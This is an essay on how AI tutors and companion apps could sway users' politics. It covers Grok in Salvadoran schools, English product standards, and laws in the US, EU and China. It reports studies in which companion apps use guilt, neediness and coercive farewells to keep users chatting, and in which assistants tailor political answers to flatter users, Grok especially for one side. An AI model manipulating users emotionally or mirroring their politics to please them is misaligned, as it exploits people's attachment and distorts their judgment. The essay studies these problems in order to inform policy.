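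The difference in what students were taught helps reconcile the two results. At the American university, Democratic instructors assigned much the same material as their colleagues teaching the same course. In China, the content itself changed for every pupil who started high school in a province from a given year on, and pupils were tested on it. The American result is mildly reassuring about an AI tutor with a slight political slant in its wording, but the Chinese textbooks are the better comparison if someone rewrites what the tutor teaches.

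### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced an agreement with El Salvador's government to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. The company promised to develop "curriculum-aligned" tutoring with the government. According to the news report *El Salvador to use Elon Musk’s Grok in public education*, President Nayib Bukele was already reforming the schools to emphasise discipline and courtesy and had banned "inclusive language".

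The number of pupils who now use Grok is hard to establish. In August 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that there would be great news within a week (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). In a post on X on 5 September, Bukele described a pilot with AI tutors in 171 public schools. He wrote that it had since grown to more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school in 18 months, but he did not name the model. The pilot had been running for just over a year, so it began months before the agreement with xAI.

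A separate account, Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), describes a World Bank-backed reform that provides virtual tutors. The reform started with ten schools in 2024 and aims to reach about 500,000 students. This may well be the programme Bukele meant, but that doesn't mean its tutors run on Grok.

Bukele boasted that the pilot's pupils had done about as well as the averages for Sweden and Germany on PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that he later had to clarify that the results did not describe the whole country. A test of school subjects would not reveal a political slant in the tutor. Grok was the only one of six models to stand out in the Swedish study of political bias. That is a good reason to test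 a Salvadoran version, but it is not evidence that such a version is slanted. Nothing in xAI's announcement suggests that the government asked for a slant.

### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) lists what the Department expects of AI products in English schools. In January, the Department added sections on manipulation and on pupils' emotional and cognitive development. The Department says products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", such as flattery, misleading the user, unjustified confidence and threats to withhold benefits. They should also avoid phrases such as "I think", and should give hints before answers so that pupils do the work themselves.

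The Department's product standards do not mention political balance. Some would still help, since the economics teacher's remark about Obama would fail the standard on unjustified confidence. But a calm, modest answer that left out one side could pass them all. A school that uses the tutor still has a duty of balance under section 407, and could breach it even if the tutor meets every standard.

In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) links many of the changes to what students asked for in a consultation, and suspects that many tools in schools do not yet meet the new expectations. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the Department is now working with the university on practical examples. A useful example would be a pupil asking about politics.

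### A pupil asks whether a tax is fair

Suppose the fourteen-year-old asks his tutor whether a 10% sales tax is fair. A good answer might start by comparing two households. One earns £20,000 and spends £18,000 of it, so it pays £1,800 in tax, or 9% of its income. The other earns £100,000 and spends £60,000, so it pays £6,000, or 6%.

The richer household pays more sales tax, but a smaller share of its income. This is arithmetic, so the tutor should correct a pupil who writes that the richer household pays less tax. Whether the tax is fair depends on what the pupil thinks fairness requires. Some people want everyone to pay the same rate on what they buy, while others want those who can afford more to pay a larger share of their income. The facts are also disputed, because the gap in the share of income paid shrinks if the richer household later spends its savings and pays the tax on those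 purchases.

| Rule | What a good answer does | What would break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Section 406 | Explains that people disagree about fairness | Calls the tax unfair as if the 9% and 6% had proved it |
| Section 407 | Gives at least two clearly different views | Gives three versions of the same objection |
| Beutelsbach: no overwhelming | Leaves him to reach a conclusion | Asks leading questions that allow only one |
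| Beutelsbach: show controversy | Includes the dispute about savings | Presents one measure of the burden as the only one |
| Beutelsbach: pupils' interests | Shows him how to work out what different families would pay, and who could change the tax | Treats the tax only as an exam topic |
| England's product standards | Asks him to attempt a first step | Writes the essay, or praises whichever side he picks |

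If a student asks for their opinion on a political issue, a human teacher in England could answer with care. An AI tutor should instead say that it does not take sides, and offer the best case for whichever view the student finds less convincing.

In its product standards, the Department wants tutors to draw out a pupil's own thinking before they help, and to record his prompts and their replies. A tutor that starts by asking each pupil whether he supports the tax would therefore collect the political opinions of a whole school. It can avoid this by asking what "fair" could mean, or by having him calculate what each household pays. The Department limits the use of personal information that a tutor stores for monitoring, and schools should apply the same limit to political opinions.

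This is more pressing when AI also marks pupils' work, which is one of the uses the Department lists. A pupil who suspects that the system prefers one answer has a reason to write it. Some teachers in Hess and McAvoy's study had a similar worry about their students. A school can check whether the marking tool favours one side by submitting pairs of equally good essays that reach opposite conclusions. The tool should not have access to what a pupil told the tutor.

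### Who decides which questions are settled

The tutor treated the arithmetic as settled and fairness as open, and someone has to make that distinction for every topic. Hess and McAvoy call an issue open if it has traction in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. This test works well for policy questions, such as whether a country should have a particular tax, but badly for factual claims, because a party could make any fact count as open by denying it in its platform. The Department instead tells teachers that they need not present opposing views when there is a factual consensus.

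The two tests work best together, with tutors judging factual claims by the evidence and using politics to decide which policies and values are open to debate. As with the minimum wage, a tutor asked about immigration and wages should give the range of economists' findings and discuss the policy dispute separately.

English teachers draw these lines themselves, one lesson at a time. They make mistakes, but not all the same ones, and a pupil will have many teachers. With a national AI tutor, one company or ministry would draw them for every pupil.

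Parents' complaints would be an uneven check on a tutor's political slant. *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* (Torres, 2026), a survey of 537 Americans, found that 57% wanted public schools to promote no political views. But partisans were about one and a half times as likely to object to a teacher revealing his vote when he had backed the other side's candidate. If the parents in a town like their tutor's slant, they may never report it. Whoever configures the tutor should therefore publish the list of questions it treats as settled, with the evidence for each, so that people elsewhere can challenge the list.

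### When a government sets both the curriculum and the tutor

A government that controls both the textbook and the AI tutor can use the tutor to defend the textbook's claims when a pupil objects, and could see from the tutor's log which pupils had objected. Cantoni and colleagues could compare China's old and new textbooks because both were in print. A tutor's answers are private, and a ministry could change them overnight without publishing a new edition for anyone to compare with the old one.

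Democratic governments have good reasons to set a curriculum and to want AI tutors to follow it. A tutor that taught different history from the exam would prepare pupils badly for it. But letting the same officials write the tutor's instructions on current politics is dangerous, because they have a direct interest in its answers. Section 406 offers only partial protection, since it names local authorities, governing bodies and headteachers but not ministers.

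The ministry could decide what the tutor teaches in each subject, while an independent body approves and publishes the tutor's political instructions. Universities and opposition parties could test it through pupil accounts. Letting schools choose between several tutors would also help, although a town could then pick the one that favors its own politics. A government that wants to slant the tutor will not adopt these measures voluntarily. But it needs a company to supply the model, and the company can refuse to sign a contract unless the instructions are published and outsiders have the right to test the tutor.

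## AI companions

A lonely man who talks to a companion app every evening can delete it whenever he likes, but he would then lose its company. If he keeps it, he may fear losing its approval over his politics, even though it can't dismiss him as an employer could or lower his marks as a school could. An employer has to decide to threaten someone, but an app's replies might happen to turn shorter and cooler after he names a candidate, which can make him anxious even if nobody at the company intended it.

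A companion app cannot see its user's ballot, so he could pretend to agree with it and vote as he likes. But if he thinks of it as a friend, he may not want to deceive it, and may find it easier to adopt its view than to hide his own.

A user can become more dependent on a companion app even as they enjoy it less. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and this was more common with the friendly versions. When the trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

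### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The best evidence that companion apps put emotional pressure on users comes from how the apps respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for tactics such as guilt, neediness and hints that the user would miss something.

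| App | Replies that used an emotional tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%. The replies came from real products responding to goodbyes from simulated users.

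The count includes some fairly mild messages. About a third of the tactics suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might also say. Messages that implied the user could not leave, such as one in which the companion grabs the user's arm, made up about 5% of all replies from the five apps. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, so some of the pressure may come from a character's author rather than the company.

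The tactics keep people chatting longer, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones. On average, participants stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a plain farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages when the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they went. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the plain farewell.

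Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing after a companion's manipulative farewell, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person whom the companion had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The needy and coercive messages made them more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people talking longest, did no worse than a plain farewell, so the most effective tactic is also the least risky for a company.

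These experiments did not involve politics, and staying for another minute is a much smaller concession than voting against one's own judgment. If a companion said "if you cared about me, you'd vote for her", the message would resemble the needy ones and would probably annoy many users. Saying that it had just learned something about a candidate would be closer to the more effective message. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden persuader rarely found an opening to raise its subject, but a companion that can make its user curious could create such openings.

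De Freitas and colleagues found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the curiosity tactic works without a long relationship. Guilt might require one, since they suggest that a brief chat with a stranger creates too little closeness for guilt to matter. That could change after a year of evening conversations.

### Flattery and political agreement

If an AI companion depends on its user's affection, agreeing with the user serves it better than arguing. Kirk and colleagues also used standard tests of flattery to measure how often their model gave in to a user's opinion. The rate rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Both settings were slightly more extreme than those used in the trial with people.

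Several general assistants already adapt their political answers to the user. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In the conversations about abortion, an invented user revealed his views in small talk and then asked whether abortion should be legal. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

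GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, averaging 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek's model declined to answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it did answer, it averaged 8.2 with the liberal users and 0.1 with the conservative ones. Google's Gemma declined to answer any of them. Grok gave conservative users the answer they wanted but gave liberal users a centrist one, so a model can flatter one side more than the other.

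All six assistants moved towards the user's taste when the subject was pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that they are able to do the same on politics but are restrained by policy. A companion could mirror its users' politics more if its maker leaves out this policy, or weakens it to make the product more agreeable.

Such flattery would tend to make the man surer of the opinion he already had, and perhaps more likely to vote, but it would seldom change how he votes. The effects on an election might largely cancel out if a companion did this equally for everyone, but not if it encouraged only one side, as Grok came close to doing on abortion.

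Flattery may also make him less patient with people who disagree. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from an AI made later conversations with humans feel like more effort. Those who received it were also less satisfied with their social lives. If the same is true of political conversations, a companion could weaken the influence of friends who might have changed his mind, even without arguing for any political view.

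### The missing political test

Researchers have worried for years that AI companions could influence their users' politics. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a hypothetical virtual partner that recommends a restaurant that paid for the mention, and then a user who messages that partner after a candidates' debate. Yet no published experiment appears to have tested whether a companion app can change its users' politics, or even how such apps answer political questions.

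Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing whether friendly chatbots are more persuasive about policy. In their trial's policy debates, the chatbot always argued in favour of the policy, and the researchers recorded participants' support for the policy before and after each conversation. Their main results concern attachment and well-being, but the same data could show whether the friendly versions were more persuasive. The only hint so far comes from Yazan and colleagues, who found that warmth did not make an assistant more persuasive in a single conversation with someone who had not talked to it before.

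Some users might welcome political advice from an AI companion. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed and interviewed people who heavily used ChatGPT or Replika. One 23-year-old man thought AI might be better than humans at selecting political candidates, while others worried about the biases of algorithms and developers. Many felt that citizenship and government should remain human matters.

Researchers could adapt the study of farewells to test, at low cost, whether companion apps treat users differently based on their politics. They could create pairs of simulated users who differ only in whom they plan to vote for, have each one announce it, and compare how warmly the companion responds and how it says goodbye. They would need more than 200 replies for each side, because with only 200, chance alone could easily produce a nine-point gap if an app used emotional tactics in 37% of its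 farewells.

### What the new laws cover

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in 2025, as part of its budget. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. California followed in October with SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Operators there must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and report on it each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a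 break, and the chatbot may not produce sexually explicit material for them.

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, many of them modelled on California's. JCOTS lists what most of the proposals have in common, including disclosure, crisis protocols, reporting and protection for minors, but the list does not include political influence. In its 2025 report, the commission named "democratic culture" as one of the areas that needed attention, but public concern has since moved to health and well-being after several suicides.

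A few laws and proposals could indirectly limit political influence by AI companions. Some states restrict manipulative design for minors, which might cover a companion that acts hurt over a teenager's political views. A Virginia bill that the legislature sent for study would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce that risk. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommends that all users be able to leave a chat without being manipulated. It also advises legislators to regulate design features instead of content. That advice is sensible because a US law against political recommendations by chatbots would face a free-speech challenge, perhaps on behalf of users who want to hear them.

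The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering political pressure. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

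If a companion app told the lonely man that it would feel abandoned if he voted for a particular candidate, that could well count as a manipulative technique. It would be harder to show that the technique distorted his vote, because the ballot is secret. Showing significant harm would be harder still, because it is unclear whether being manipulated into voting for a candidate he would not otherwise have chosen counts as harm. The Act also does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. A lawyer could argue that it is a social situation, but the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

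The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which will subject them to duties such as human oversight but will not ban them. A companion app would fall outside that category unless its maker intended it to influence votes. As Timoneda notes, the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models concern transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

China's rules deal with politics most directly, but mainly to protect the state. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and bar anything that endangers national unity. In April 2026 five agencies issued measures on human-like AI services, effective 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the measures as a response to emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Providers must look for signs of distress, limit excessive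 use and give users control over their data, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. The measures exempt workplace assistants and education platforms.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw China's draft rules on human-like AI as a move well beyond the country's earlier focus on controlling content. The draft still barred content that endangers national security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), and the final version lists protecting national security among its aims. Limits on dependence would help users no matter who was trying to influence them. But the content rules would not stop a companion from steering users towards the government's view, and might encourage it.

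| Law | Main concerns | Does it cover political influence? |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California, 2025 | Self-harm, disclosure and, in California, minors and reporting | No |
| Other state laws, 2026 | Much the same, plus false claims to be a licensed professional | Not in the provisions most share |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation and exploitation that cause significant harm | Possibly, but harm would be hard to show |
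| China, 2023 and 2026 | Political content, dependence and distress | Yes, but to protect the state |

### Friends talk about politics

The best argument against making AI companions reticent about politics is that friends talk about it. They complain about the government, tease each other about their votes and sometimes change each other's minds. A companion that has opinions about films, football and the user's sister but won't discuss the election is a poorer friend. The user may have no one else to talk to at the time, so the companion's silence would leave them to think about their vote alone.

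Strict rules can also be condescending. Sara Megan Kay, who has had a companion on the app Replika since 2021, says that most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into. "We're lonely, not stupid," she says in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). No law stops adults from taking political advice from a barber or a brother-in-law, however fond of him they are.

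The reply is that a company configures the companion, whereas a brother-in-law's opinions are his own and he has to live under the government he recommends. He can also be persuaded to change his vote, while a companion may concede a point one day and follow its instructions again the next. Kay is probably right that users know they are talking to software, but they can know this without knowing who wrote its political instructions or whether someone recently changed them.

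A single app can also influence many voters in the same direction. Suppose an app has a million users who can vote, 2% of them ask it whom to choose, and its answer changes the votes of one in twenty of those who ask. If the app always favours the same candidate, all 1,000 changed votes go to that candidate. If those 20,000 people had asked their relatives instead, the advice would have been split between candidates.

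A companion app can respond coldly, in private, to a user who disagrees with it. A popular podcast host also reaches millions of people who feel they know him, and he is free to endorse a candidate, but he does so in public, as a newspaper does, and he can't treat one listener differently for disagreeing.

This reply is a good reason for a companion not to recommend candidates or claim political loyalties of its own, but it does not justify refusing to discuss rent control with someone who is worried about his rent. It is also weaker when the user writes the character himself. Someone who asks for a fiery socialist to argue with knows where the opinions come from, so the app can play the part. If he then asks in earnest how he should vote, it should step out of the role. Characters written by other people need more care, because a campaign could create an appealing one and use it to recruit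 supporters.

### When he asks whom to vote for

Suppose a man asks his AI companion who he should vote for on the evening before a mayoral election. If it names someone, its choice may reflect a bias that nobody intended. When researchers in Denmark gave several widely used models a candidate test from the country's 2022 election, the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). An experiment before Japan's February 2026 election, described by Stanford APARC, found that chatbots recommended different parties depending on which sources they could reach.

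The companion could guess his preference and praise it, which would please him but teach him nothing. It could also reply with a stock sentence about not discussing politics, but that might feel like the rejection he fears, coming from a program that has called him darling all year.

In a better answer, the companion would keep its usual tone, tell him that it won't choose for him, and ask what he cares about in this election. Say he mentions his rent and the local hospital. One candidate wants to cap rents but would merge the hospital with another, while her opponent opposes the cap and would keep the hospital open. The companion can explain this, link to an independent voter guide, and tell him which candidate is closer to him on each issue. It should leave him to decide which issue matters more. It might also ask whether he would like to talk it over with someone, such as his sister.

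He might then say that he is leaning towards the opponent and ask whether the companion is disappointed. The companion should tell him that his vote doesn't change their relationship, and it should treat him the same way the next day. It should give the same answer if he picks the other candidate, or if one of them has promised to regulate companion apps. In the last case, it should also tell him that the company has a stake in the result.

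The best-supported norm is that a companion may discuss politics when users bring it up, but should not recommend a candidate, claim a political preference of its own, or praise users' opinions to please them. Its warmth should never depend on their politics. This last rule matters most, because it addresses a pressure specific to companions and takes away nothing users could want from a friend. The case against recommending candidates is weaker, because nobody has measured how much a companion's advice would sway its users. That case is based on the scale of these apps and the companies' control over them.

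The norm should also cover what the company does with his answer. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with telling the chatbot personal things at 68 out of 100 on average. JCOTS cites a study in which companion chatbots routinely misstated their own privacy policies. The man has just revealed how he will vote and which two issues could change his mind, information a campaign would pay for. The company should not sell that information, use it to target him or keep it in his profile unless he asks it to.
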